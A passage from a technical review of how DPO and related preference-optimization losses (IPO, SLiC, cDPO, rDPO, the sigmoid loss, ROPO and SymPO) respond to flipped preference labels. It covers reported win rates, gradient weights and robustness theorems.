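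A small experiment in *PORT* suggests that DPO easily fits labels with little visible basis. The researchers split 128 pairs from Anthropic HH into two halves by how clearly the initial model separated the better response from the worse one, then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on them for 30 steps. A separate reward model agreed with the correct ranking on 83% of the clearly separated pairs but only 59% of the others. DPO's loss still fell almost identically in both halves, to a low level. The experiment compared clear pairs with ambiguous ones, so it doesn't directly measure the memorization of flipped pairs.

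The harm from a memorized flip depends on how far the change spreads to the model's other responses. If the policy adjusts only the probabilities of two responses to one prompt, users may never notice. Measuring the harm therefore requires testing the model on new prompts.

### Win rates under injected flips

In 2024, Liang and colleagues reversed a random 20% or 40% of the labels in three datasets and trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on them with DPO. GPT-4 had supplied the original preferences in the two dialogue datasets, UltraFeedback Binarized and Alpaca Comparison, and people had labeled the third, TL;DR. On the dialogue datasets, GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. On TL;DR, it compared their summaries with the ones recorded as preferred. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons that the trained model won, with ties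 counted as half.

| Model | Dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B | TL;DR | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | TL;DR | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

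The win rate fell in every row, by 4 to 8 points on the dialogue datasets and by 13 and 22 points on TL;DR. The 90.6% in the first row is the published score of *zephyr-7b-beta*, which the researchers did not train themselves, so the first drop in that row is between models from different training runs. The researchers also chose the learning rate and $\beta$ on the data without added flips and kept them for the noisy runs, so a different $\beta$ might have reduced some of the drops.

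Liang and colleagues attribute the larger drop on TL;DR to summarization being more objective than dialogue, which they say makes it more sensitive to noise. Another possible reason is that the TL;DR labels already contained more errors. In the earlier comparison, the model used as a second judge disagreed with 20% of them. If that were the error rate, flipping 20% of the labels would raise it to 32%, and flipping 40% would raise it to 44%. These totals are lower than the sums because some flips would correct existing errors. The differences in $\beta$ and in the opponents could also have contributed.

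Longer training made the models trained on flipped labels worse. On TL;DR with 20% flips, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 56.8% after the first epoch to 48.6% after the third, and Llama-2-7B's fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. Without added flips, Llama-2-7B improved from 49.0% to 53.6% between the first epoch and the second. The evaluation used 500 posts, so each figure has a standard error of about two points. The decline for Llama-2-7B could be chance, but the larger decline for Mistral-7B is less likely to be. Memorization would explain the Mistral-7B decline, but shrinkage alone doesn't predict it, because in the simple model the margin rises to its stopping point and stays there.

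Gao and colleagues tested noise rates up to 50%. Below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points, but above 40% it could lower performance by 20 to 30 points. Liang and colleagues cite the 30-point drop as a result for DPO without mentioning that it applies only at high noise rates. The steep drop near 50% fits the data requirement above, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half.

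Preference training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate was above 50%. With completely random labels, the win rate fell below 50%, which Gao and colleagues take to mean that training had become harmful. With unlimited data, random labels would give $q = 1/2$ for every pair and leave the policy at the reference, so the harm most likely comes from fitting chance patterns in a finite dataset.

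Newer measurements show the same decline. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, some with flipped labels, and compared it with a model that DPO had trained on the unflipped labels. A reward model judged the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts. Equally good models would each win 50% of the comparisons, so a win rate below 50% indicates that the flips made the model worse. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

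| Flip rate | DPO | rDPO with the true flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% |

rDPO recovers most of the loss at 10% flips but only about a third of it at 30%. As in the simulations, restoring the average strength of the preferences isn't enough, and the remainder grows with the flip rate.

These runs used $\beta = 0.01$. In the published Hugging Face run with the same $\beta$, the weight ratio at the average held-out margin was only 1.9. If the ratio was similar here, flipped labels did considerable damage without getting much more weight than clean ones. Some of the damage would come from 30% of the pairs training the model toward the worse response, which they do under any loss that depends only on the margin.

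A second epoch on noisy labels didn't hurt in this experiment. Averaged over the flip rates, plain DPO won about 30% of comparisons after one epoch and 40.7% after two. Luo and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA), which may have limited memorization.

*PORT* reports that after safety training on Anthropic HH, DPO models gave safe responses to 45% of test prompts with 20% of labels flipped, 42% with 30% flipped and 38% with 40% flipped. It gives no figure without added flips, so the total drop is unknown. The rate was also 38% when the researchers flipped 40% of labels but made flips more likely on close pairs instead of spreading them evenly. Gao and colleagues likewise found little difference between the three types of noise they tested. These results don't cover biases that reverse the majority of labels on some prompts, which should do the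 most harm according to the theory.

### Do flipped pairs dominate the gradient?

The win rates show that flips are harmful, but they don't measure how much of the gradient comes from flipped pairs. The closest measurement is in the 2024 preprint by Liang and colleagues, who computed the DPO loss of every training pair for Llama-2-7B on TL;DR. Among the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, about 34% had labels that the researchers had flipped.

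DPO gives each pair a weight of $1 - e^{-\ell}$, which rises with the loss $\ell$, so the pairs with the highest loss also have the highest weight. Roughly two thirds of the most heavily weighted pairs therefore had labels that the researchers had not flipped.

The preprint doesn't state the flip rate for this measurement. If it was 20%, flipped pairs were 1.7 times as common in the top group as in the whole dataset. If it was 40%, they were less common there than elsewhere, which would be hard to explain, so 20% is more likely.

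In that case, 16.5% of the pairs outside the top group were flipped. If the weights within each group were about equal, flipped pairs would have had between 16.5% and 34% of the total weight. For example, they would have had 22% if the average weight was 0.8 in the top group and 0.4 in the rest, which is close to the 20% they would have had if every pair weighed the same.

The modest figure makes sense if many preferences are weak. For pairs with $P^* = 0.6$ and a flip rate of 30%, the optimal policy under DPO gives the better response a probability of only 0.54, so a clean pair has weight 0.46 and a flipped one 0.54. Liang and colleagues calculate that a policy in training would have to be within four percentage points of this optimum to guarantee that a flipped pair has a higher loss than a clean one.

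They also report that the losses of flipped and clean pairs became more alike in the second epoch, as would be expected if the policy were memorizing the labels. However, they measured these losses relative to the model from the end of the first epoch, so the losses reflect only what changed during the second epoch, not how well the policy had fitted the flipped labels overall.

The 34% counts only the flips the researchers added. If 10% of the original labels were already wrong, and those pairs had losses as high as the flipped ones, wrong labels would make up about 47% of the top group. If 20% were wrong, the share would be about 64%. These estimates are probably too high, because natural errors tend to fall on close pairs, where the policy has little confidence and the loss stays moderate. But both kinds of wrong labels together may have come closer to a majority than the added flips did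 alone.

Luo and colleagues report a similar result for a model trained with their own reweighted loss. Flipped pairs were again overrepresented among the pairs whose labels the model contradicted most strongly, but they made up only 24% to 50% of that group, depending on whether 10%, 20% or 30% of all pairs were flipped.

A flipped pair outweighs a clean one of the same confidence, but the available measurements don't show that flipped pairs have most of the total weight. It is therefore misleading to say that they "dominate" DPO's gradient without specifying what that means. *PORT* describes the gradient late in training as "increasingly dominated by flipped labels", but this is an interpretation of a mathematical condition, not a measurement. For random flips, the condition is that the average weight of correctly labeled pairs falls below the flip rate. In the simple model with one shared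 direction, training stops exactly when that average equals the flip rate, so the condition is never met.

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured gradients while training Pythia-2.8B with DPO for three epochs on safety preferences. They tracked how much of each batch's gradient energy, a measure of the size of the pairs' gradients, came from the 30% of pairs with the largest gradients. This share rose during training, while accuracy on held-out pairs stagnated or fell. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "gradient dominance", but they identify the dominant pairs only by gradient size, so some may be flipped and others may be correctly labeled pairs that are hard for the policy to fit. The same pattern would also appear if the policy had fitted most pairs and only a few still had sizable weights.

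No published study seems to have logged gradient weights or gradient norms separately for flipped and clean pairs during DPO training. The weights would be easy to log in any experiment with injected flips, because the researchers know which labels they reversed and DPO already computes every pair's margin.

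## Convex losses and fixed corrections

DPO's weight comes from its logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-g})$, so researchers have tried other functions of the margin $g$ in its place. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats many of these methods as one family, called GPO. Each member's loss is a convex function of $g$ with a negative slope at $g = 0$. A function is convex if its slope never decreases as $g$ grows, and the negative slope at zero makes training start in the direction of the recorded label. The family includes DPO, IPO (with a squared loss) and SLiC (with a hinge loss). Tang and colleagues found that these losses performed similarly on a summarization task once $\beta$ was tuned for each.

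### What convexity rules out

No convex loss can give a flipped pair less weight than a clean pair of the same confidence. The weight is minus the slope of the loss, so if the slope never decreases with the margin, the weight never increases with it. A flipped pair has the margin $-m$ and a clean one has $m$, so

$$w(-m) \ge w(m).$$

A convex loss gives a flipped pair and a clean pair equal weight at confidence $m$ only if the weight is constant between $-m$ and $m$. For the weights to be equal at every confidence, the weight must be constant everywhere, so the loss must be a straight line. Any other loss that weights flipped and clean pairs equally, or gives clean pairs more weight, must be non-convex.

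Giving up convexity doesn't guarantee an improvement, though. The Savage loss, $1/(1+e^{g})^2$, isn't convex, although Tang and colleagues list it among their convex losses. It never exceeds 1, whereas a convex function with a downward slope must rise without limit to the left. Its weight, $2\,\sigma(-g)^2\,\sigma(g)$, redescends, but its weight ratio is $e^m$, the same as for DPO. At a confidence of 3, the flipped pair has a weight of 0.086 and the clean pair 0.004. Both weights are smaller than under DPO, but the flipped pair's is still 20 times the clean pair's.

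### The straight-line loss

With the loss $-g$, every pair has weight 1, so a clean pair contributes the gradient $-\beta v$ and its flipped copy contributes $+\beta v$. Random flips multiply the average gradient by $1-2\varepsilon$ and leave its direction unchanged throughout training.

This loss is DPO with the weight removed. Rafailov and colleagues found that it could make a model degenerate. They call it "unlikelihood" because it raises the log-probability of the recorded winner and lowers that of the loser. They used it in a movie-review experiment, sometimes with a smaller coefficient on the loser's term, but left it out of their summarization and dialogue experiments because models trained with it gave mostly meaningless responses. One sample summary of a Reddit post consists of the word "girl" followed by many lines of "when".

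Rafailov and colleagues blame lowering probabilities without constraint. The loss is linear and has no minimum, so lowering the rejected response's log-probability from −500 to −600 reduces the loss as much as lowering it from −50 to −150. Under DPO, the pair's weight would have been close to zero long before the log-probability reached −500.

A limit on the size of the parameters would stop this runaway, but the loss has another weakness. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, study it in ordinary classification, where it is known as the unhinged loss. They give a small dataset on which it fails without a single wrong label. In terms of preference pairs, take a log-linear policy with two parameters, so that each pair has a fixed vector $v$ and its margin is $\theta \cdot v$, where $\theta$ is the scaled change from the reference policy:

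| Share of pairs | Vector $v$ for the correct label |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | (1, 0) |
| 1/4 | (0.05, 0.999) |
| 1/2 | (0.05, −0.1) |

The choice $\theta = (1, 0)$ ranks every pair correctly. The straight-line loss instead moves $\theta$ along the average of the vectors, which is about (0.29, 0.20). This gives the last group a negative margin, so the policy ranks half of the pairs wrongly. The vectors in that group are short and hardly affect the average. DPO eventually ranks every pair correctly, because the weights of the other two groups fall as the policy learns them, and the last group then determines the direction of $\theta$. Long and Servedio add that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, so this failure may not be typical.

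### Squared and hinge losses

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO (identity preference optimization) in 2023. If one response always wins, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows to infinity, and IPO prevents this with a fixed target. Its loss is

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

where $h = g/\beta$ is the log-ratio gap. Minus the derivative with respect to $h$ is $1/\beta - 2h$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this weight is 10 at the start of training, where $h = 0$. It falls to zero at the target, $h = 5$, and is negative beyond it, so the policy moves back. In the other direction it grows without bound, and is 20 at $h = -5$. These numbers multiply $v$ directly, whereas DPO's multiplier is at most $\beta$, but the learning rate can absorb a difference in overall scale.

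The weight has no ceiling, but a flipped pair's weight more than doubles only if the policy overshoots the target. When the policy reaches the target on a clean pair, a flipped pair of the same confidence is at $h = -5$ and has twice its starting weight. Doubling is also the most that DPO's weight can grow.

The squared loss takes the mean of the targets, which are 5 for a clean pair and −5 for a flipped one. With 20% of labels flipped and a shared direction, training stops at $h = 0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 5 = 3$, where a clean pair has weight 4 and a flipped pair has weight 16. In this simple model, training with any margin loss stops when the ratio of flipped to clean weight reaches $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which is 4 here, but the confidence at which this happens depends on the loss.

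Random flips only change the scale of IPO's optimum. Liang and colleagues prove that flips move it from $1/(2\beta)$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)/(2\beta)$, and conclude that IPO is not noise-tolerant. But for a log-linear policy with unlimited data, flips multiply the whole change in parameters by $1-2\varepsilon$, so multiplying $\beta$ by the same factor undoes their effect exactly. For DPO, changing $\beta$ compensates only roughly.

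However, IPO's solution may be wrong even when no labels are flipped. IPO fits differences in win probability instead of reward gaps. With clean labels, it ranks B above A in the earlier example with responses A, B, C and D, and it ranks the last group wrongly on the dataset from Long and Servedio.

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), from Zhao and colleagues, uses a hinge loss. The original version, which *RainbowPO* (2024) reproduces, compares plain log-probabilities without a reference policy and uses a supervised term to keep the policy from drifting. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), a later version divides by the reference probabilities, which makes it a hinge variant of DPO. That version's loss is $\max(0,\, 1-g)$.

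The hinge loss has weight 1 below a margin of 1 and zero above. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives the same pattern for the ranking part of the original loss. A flipped pair therefore has weight 1 however confident the policy is, while a clean pair has weight 1 until the policy is confident enough and then drops out. With a shared direction, training stops at $m = 1$ for any flip rate below one half, including zero. Like the median, this stopping point depends on which response wins more often, but not by how much.

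### Two corrections for a known flip rate

The remaining convex losses keep the logistic function and correct it with an assumed flip rate $c$. Mitchell proposed *conservative DPO* (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It applies label smoothing, a standard technique in classification, and treats each label as wrong with probability $c$:

$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}}(g) = (1-c)\,\ell(g) + c\,\ell(-g), \qquad w(g) = \sigma(-g) - c.$$

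Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead, and rescale the result. They call this *robust DPO* (rDPO):

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(g) = \frac{(1-c)\,\ell(g) - c\,\ell(-g)}{1-2c}, \qquad w(g) = \sigma(-g) + \frac{c}{1-2c}.$$

Since $\ell(-g) = \ell(g) + g$, cDPO and rDPO are both DPO plus a multiple of the straight-line loss. The multiple is negative for cDPO, which lowers every weight by a constant, and positive for rDPO, which raises every weight by a constant.

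cDPO simulates flipped labels instead of correcting for them. On clean labels, its loss equals the average DPO loss when labels are flipped at random at rate $c$. If 20% of the labels really are flipped and $c = 0.2$, the policy learns as if 32% were flipped. In the shared-direction model, it then stops at a margin of 0.75, compared with 1.39 for DPO. Smoothing does limit how far the policy can memorize a flipped label, because a pair's weight becomes negative once its margin exceeds $\ln\frac{1-c}{c}$, which is 1.39 here.

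rDPO undoes the flips on average. Suppose $c = \varepsilon$, and let $g$ be the margin of a pair under its correct label. The recorded label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, so the expected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2\ell(g) - \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-g) + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-g) - \varepsilon^2\ell(g)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(g),$$

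because $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$. That is the DPO loss on the correct label. The next table shows how this works with a shared direction, a confidence of 1 and $c = \varepsilon = 0.2$. The net pull is 0.8 times the clean weight minus 0.2 times the flipped weight.

| Loss | Clean pair's weight | Flipped pair's weight | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 0.27 | – | 0.27 |
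| DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| cDPO | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| rDPO | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0.27 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that each flipped pair pulls the policy harder in the wrong direction under rDPO than under DPO. But rDPO adds the same constant to the weights of flipped and correct pairs, which lowers the ratio between them, from 2.7 to 1.8 in the table. As the policy's confidence grows, the ratio under rDPO rises toward 4 but never reaches it. Training would stop at a ratio of 4, so the policy keeps learning, as it would on clean labels.

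### What the unbiased loss costs

The correction makes the gradient noisier. A flip shifts a pair's gradient by $\beta v/(1-2\varepsilon)$, compared with $\beta v$ under DPO, which is 1.7 times as much at 20% flips and 5 times as much at 40%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound the variance of the loss, but only before the division by $1-2\varepsilon$. They also prove that for log-linear policies, and with data that cover every feature, rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels. Sampling error gave the same factor for close pairs in the previous section, so rDPO doesn't recover the information that the flips destroyed.

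rDPO also requires the flip rate, $c$, as an input. If a fraction $q$ of labels favors one response, rDPO's optimal probability for that response is $(q-c)/(1-2c)$. In the earlier example with $P^* = 0.9$ and 20% flips, $q$ was 0.74. The correct setting, $c = 0.2$, gives back 0.9. Setting $c = 0.1$ gives 0.8, because an estimate that is too low corrects only part of the shrinkage. An estimate that is too high can leave the loss with no minimum. With $c = 0.3$, for example, the formula gives 1.1, which is above 1 and so can't be a probability, and the margin grows without limit.

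Even when $c$ is the correct flip rate, the loss on an individual pair has no minimum. A pair with a single label has $q$ equal to 0 or 1, and its weight never falls below $c/(1-2c)$, which is one third at $c = 0.2$. A flipped pair that the policy has already memorized therefore keeps at least this weight, whereas its weight under DPO would be close to zero. The loss's unbiasedness helps only to the extent that errors on similar pairs cancel.

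Before turning to cDPO, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues pass over another correction, which puts the label flips into the probability model and uses the negative log-probability of the recorded label, $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(g) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-g)]$. They object that the average of this loss is not the clean DPO loss. With unlimited data, though, its optimum is the true preference probability. The loss is non-convex, and its weight falls back toward zero as the model disagrees more strongly with the recorded label. At 20% flips and a confidence of 3, a flipped pair has a weight of 0.12 and a clean one 0.035, compared with 1.29 and 0.38 under rDPO. The ratio of flipped to clean weight is 3.4 in both cases. The cDPO loss is a convex upper bound on this loss, but its weight does not fall back toward zero for such pairs. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did not include the non-convex loss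 in their experiments.

### How the corrections performed

In their main experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. They used 10,000 pairs and flipped each label with a probability of 40%. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct labels and also scored the trained models, with these average scores after 1,000 steps:

| Training | Score |
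|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

rDPO matched training on clean labels, but the setting suited it. The researchers had injected the flips and therefore knew the rate. They formed six pairs from every four reviews, so each review appeared in several pairs and errors could cancel, and they removed pairs with nearly equal scores. The order of the other four methods is less certain, since DPO's score was 0.93 after 200 steps and 0.72 after 400.

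They also applied both corrections to the reward model in ordinary RLHF, again with 40% of the labels flipped. The final score was 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. Smoothing helped the reward model, although it had not helped DPO.

The rDPO paper tests assumed flip rates $c$ from 0.1 to 0.4 on Anthropic HH, where the true rate is unknown, and finds that 0.1 works best, well below the usual estimate of 25%. With GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

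The comparison by Liang and colleagues is less favorable to rDPO. It covers the same two models and three datasets as their DPO results above. The averages over the six combinations are:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.3% | 59.3% | 55.3% |
| IPO | 64.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| rDPO | 63.4% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| cDPO | 59.9% | 55.9% | 52.6% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, rDPO did better than DPO in all six combinations, though by only half a point in two of them. Without added flips, it did worse in all six. If the original labels already contain many errors, the correction should help even without added flips, so either the added variance outweighed the benefit or the existing errors are not random. Liang and colleagues also retuned $c$ for each dataset and noise level, an advantage that DPO and IPO did not have.

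IPO's average combines very different results. With Llama-2-7B on TL;DR and 40% flips, IPO won 51.6% of its comparisons and DPO won 35.2%, but with Mistral-7B on the same dataset, IPO won 45.2% and DPO won 49.6%. The cDPO results need some caution, because the preprint gives the cDPO loss with its two coefficients swapped. Training with that loss would push the policy toward the response recorded as worse. The swap is probably a misprint, since cDPO had the best result of the four methods for Llama-2-7B on Alpaca Comparison without added flips.

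### Long and Servedio's theorem

Random flips can harm training with a convex loss much more than these win rates suggest. Long and Servedio proved this in 2010 for boosting, a technique that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Their theorem applies to every convex loss that has a continuous derivative, never increases with the margin, slopes downward at zero and approaches zero for large margins. The logistic loss meets these conditions. For any such loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, there is a dataset of three points that a linear rule classifies perfectly when the labels are clean, but the rule that minimizes the loss on the flipped data gets half of the clean data wrong.

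The three groups of vectors from the straight-line example show this for DPO. With 20% random flips and unlimited data, the DPO loss is lowest at $\theta \approx (1.61, 0.96)$. The margins of the three groups are then 1.61, 1.04 and −0.016, so the policy misranks the last group, which contains half of all pairs. That group's margin is positive only if the first parameter is more than twice the second. On clean labels, the first parameter can grow large enough for this. With flips, the flipped pairs in the first group pull it back down, while the second group keeps the second parameter close to 1. The policy therefore misranks pairs it trained on, whereas in the previous section's example with four responses, the flips made it misrank only a comparison missing from the dataset.

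The weights also explain the failure in boosting. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) finds that, in a version with 21 features, mislabeled examples with large margins have weights close to one, while each hard, correctly labeled example has a small weight. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) flipped 10% of the labels in the same problem. Error rates on clean data ranged from about 10%, for a method with a non-convex loss, to 28%, although a simple majority vote of the features makes no errors.

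The conditions exclude several of the losses above. The hinge loss has a corner, IPO's loss rises again beyond its target, and the straight-line and rDPO losses fall without limit instead of approaching zero. Even so, the hinge, IPO and straight-line losses also misrank the last group when 20% of the labels are flipped. Given enough data, rDPO with the correct flip rate ranks that group correctly, because its loss averaged over the flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels.

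Later papers often state the theorem too broadly. *What killed the Convex Booster ?* (2022) collects examples, including the claim that any method based on such a loss is "inherently ill-suited to random label noise". The theorem only proves that a bad dataset exists for each loss and flip rate, and it assumes a linear model with fixed features. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) had cautioned that the lack of robustness might come from the loss, the algorithm or their combination.

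For language models, assuming fixed features corresponds to training only the last layer. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, and a policy that could set every pair's margin independently would keep the right ranking under random flips. Real policies lie between these two cases, so the theorem shows what can go wrong with DPO but not how often it does. Experiments in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) support using a non-convex loss to handle random label noise, though only for boosting.

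## The sigmoid loss and ROPO

The sigmoid loss is the best-known non-convex alternative to DPO's loss for handling flipped pairs. DPO's loss is $-\log \sigma(g)$, and dropping the logarithm gives

$$\ell(g) = 1 - \sigma(g) = \sigma(-g).$$

This is the probability that the policy gives to the opposite of the recorded label, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Since $\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$, the weight is

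$$w(g) = \sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g).$$

The weight equals DPO's weight times $\sigma(g)$, the probability of the recorded label. At a margin of 3, this extra factor is 0.95 and barely changes the weight. At a margin of −3, it is 0.047 and cuts the weight from 0.95 to 0.045. Flipping a pair's label replaces $g$ with $-g$, which only swaps the two factors, so a mislabeled pair always has the same weight as a correctly labeled pair with a margin of the same size. The weight peaks at 1/4 when $g = 0$ and approaches zero as the margin grows in either direction, so it is bounded and redescending.

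Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) derived the loss in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, the first version of the ROPO paper. They wanted to give less weight to labels that the policy strongly contradicts, so they multiplied DPO's weight by $\sigma(g)$ and integrated the result to get the loss.

### Flips shrink the gradient without turning it

If all pairs have the same confidence, they get equal weights, so the flipped pairs' share of the total weight stays at $\varepsilon$. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, at a confidence of 3, the 800 clean pairs have a total weight of 36 and the 200 flipped pairs have 9, so the flipped share is 20%, compared with 83% under DPO.

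Under random flips, the direction of the average gradient doesn't change either. Let $g$ be a pair's margin under the correct label and $v$ the direction for that label. The pair's expected gradient is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\,w(g)\,\beta v + \varepsilon\, w(-g)\,\beta v = -(1-2\varepsilon)\,w(g)\,\beta v.$$

The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is the same for every pair, so the average gradient is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the average gradient on clean labels, whatever the policy's parameters. With unlimited data, plain gradient descent follows the same path as on clean labels, but more slowly.

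On the three-group dataset from Long and Servedio, gradient descent on the sigmoid loss therefore ends with the same ranking with or without flipped labels. That ranking is correct because the first two groups lose weight as the policy learns them, as they do under DPO with clean labels. When 20% of the labels are flipped, DPO misranks half of the pairs.

With limited data, close pairs still need about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, as with rDPO.

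### The symmetric-loss condition

The sigmoid loss has these properties because $\sigma(-g) + \sigma(g) = 1$. A *symmetric loss* is any loss for which

$$\ell(g) + \ell(-g) = K$$

for some constant $K$. The condition comes from research on classification with noisy labels. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson used it for two classes in 2015, and Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry applied a version for any number of classes to deep networks in 2017. In their version, the losses for all the possible labels of an example must add up to a constant.

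For preference pairs, the proof takes one line. The expected loss under random flips is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-g) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) + \varepsilon K.$$

With a symmetric loss, if one policy has a lower average loss than another on clean labels, it also has a lower average loss when labels are flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The best policy is therefore the same in both cases, even if the model is too simple to rank every pair correctly. This property is called *noise tolerance*. rDPO has it only when its assumed flip rate is right, while a symmetric loss doesn't require an assumed rate.

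The straight-line loss is also symmetric, but it never levels off. The *ramp loss* is symmetric and does level off, with weight 1/2 for margins between −1 and 1 and zero weight outside that range.

If the flip rate varies between pairs, each pair's contribution to the gradient shrinks by its own factor, and the average gradient can change direction. The best policy stays the same if it fits the correct labels perfectly and every pair's flip rate is below one half, because it then minimizes each pair's contribution to the loss.

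### What symmetric losses guarantee

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to language models in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, and call the resulting method SymPO (symmetric preference optimization). They prove, as their main theorem, that with unlimited data and random flips, SymPO yields a policy with a higher expected true reward than the reference policy. This follows because the policy that minimizes a symmetric loss gives better responses higher implicit rewards, and any policy that does so must improve on the reference.

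As stated, the ordering step would also apply to DPO. It requires only a *classification-calibrated* loss, which roughly means that the minimizer predicts the more frequent label. DPO's logistic loss is calibrated in this sense, and random flips don't change which label is more frequent.

However, the proof assumes each pair's margin can take its best value independently of the others. Under DPO with flipped labels, there may be no set of rewards whose differences equal all the best margins, as in the earlier example with responses A, B, C and D. The sigmoid loss avoids this conflict because its best margins are all infinite. If the rewards are in the right order, widening the gaps between them moves every margin toward its best value at once.

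The theorem also assumes that the data cover every possible pair. In the four-response example, nobody compares A with B. If each reward can move freely, training with the sigmoid loss eventually ranks B above A even without any flips. The margins of the three recorded pairs end up growing at about the same pace, and B's lead over D is the sum of two of them. With clean labels, DPO correctly ranks A above B. Noise tolerance means only that flips don't change the ranking, which can be wrong even with clean labels.

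Nishimori and colleagues also claim that symmetric losses tolerate *asymmetric* noise, where the flip rate depends on whether the first or second response is better. Suppose a dataset always lists GPT-4's response first, and that response is better in 80% of pairs. Annotators label those pairs correctly but guess on the other 20%, so 10% of all labels are wrong. According to the paper, randomly swapping the order of the responses makes this equivalent to flipping every label with a probability of 10%.

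Swapping equalizes the average flip rates for the two positions, but the same pairs still have the wrong labels. A symmetric loss would give full weight to the pairs that GPT-4 wins and, on average, no weight to those it loses, so the policy might simply learn to imitate GPT-4. The equivalence holds when the order is random to begin with, for example when annotators tend to favor whichever response they see first. The paper acknowledges that its analysis leaves out flip rates that depend on the individual pair, such as higher rates when the responses are similar.

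### Every preference becomes certain

Noise tolerance has a price, which the latest version of the ROPO paper states as its Theorem 3.4. If $q$ is again the share of recorded labels that favor $y_1$, and $p$ the policy's probability that $y_1$ wins, the average sigmoid loss is

$$q(1-p) + (1-q)\,p = q + (1-2q)\,p.$$

This is linear in $p$, so its minimum is at $p = 1$ if $q$ is above one half and at $p = 0$ if it is below. Flips don't move the minimum because they leave $q$ on the same side of one half. The strength of the preference doesn't move it either, so the optimal policy treats a response that 51% of annotators prefer the same as one that 99% prefer.

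With the sigmoid loss, any reward gap is enough to push the policy away from the reference without limit, whatever the value of $\beta$, so only the learning rate and length of training keep the policy close to the reference. Nishimori and colleagues note that no symmetric loss can recover the size of the rewards.

The sigmoid loss also amplifies errors in small samples. If three of five similar pairs favor the worse response, DPO gives that response a 60% probability of being preferred, but the sigmoid loss pushes the probability toward 100%.

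Pairs with margins far from zero also have little effect on the policy. Suppose the policy has learned from other pairs to rank a correctly labeled pair wrongly, with a margin of −5. Under the sigmoid loss, that pair has 2.7% of its starting weight, whereas under DPO its weight has almost doubled. Every pair starts at full weight, but if the policy makes a confident mistake early in training, it is hard to correct later.

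### ROPO's mixture

Liang and colleagues worried that the sigmoid loss alone might hold back performance on clean data, so ROPO (robust preference optimization) keeps some of the DPO loss. They describe the combination as a trade-off between "radical and conservative" gradients. The first version of the paper adds the two losses with separate coefficients. The latest version uses a single parameter $\alpha$:

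$$\ell_{\text{ROPO}}(g) = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(g) + \alpha\,\sigma(-g)\Big].$$

The DPO term contributes the weight $\sigma(-g)$, and the sigmoid term contributes $\alpha\,\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)$. Together they give

$$w(g) = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-g)\,\big(1 + \alpha\,\sigma(g)\big).$$

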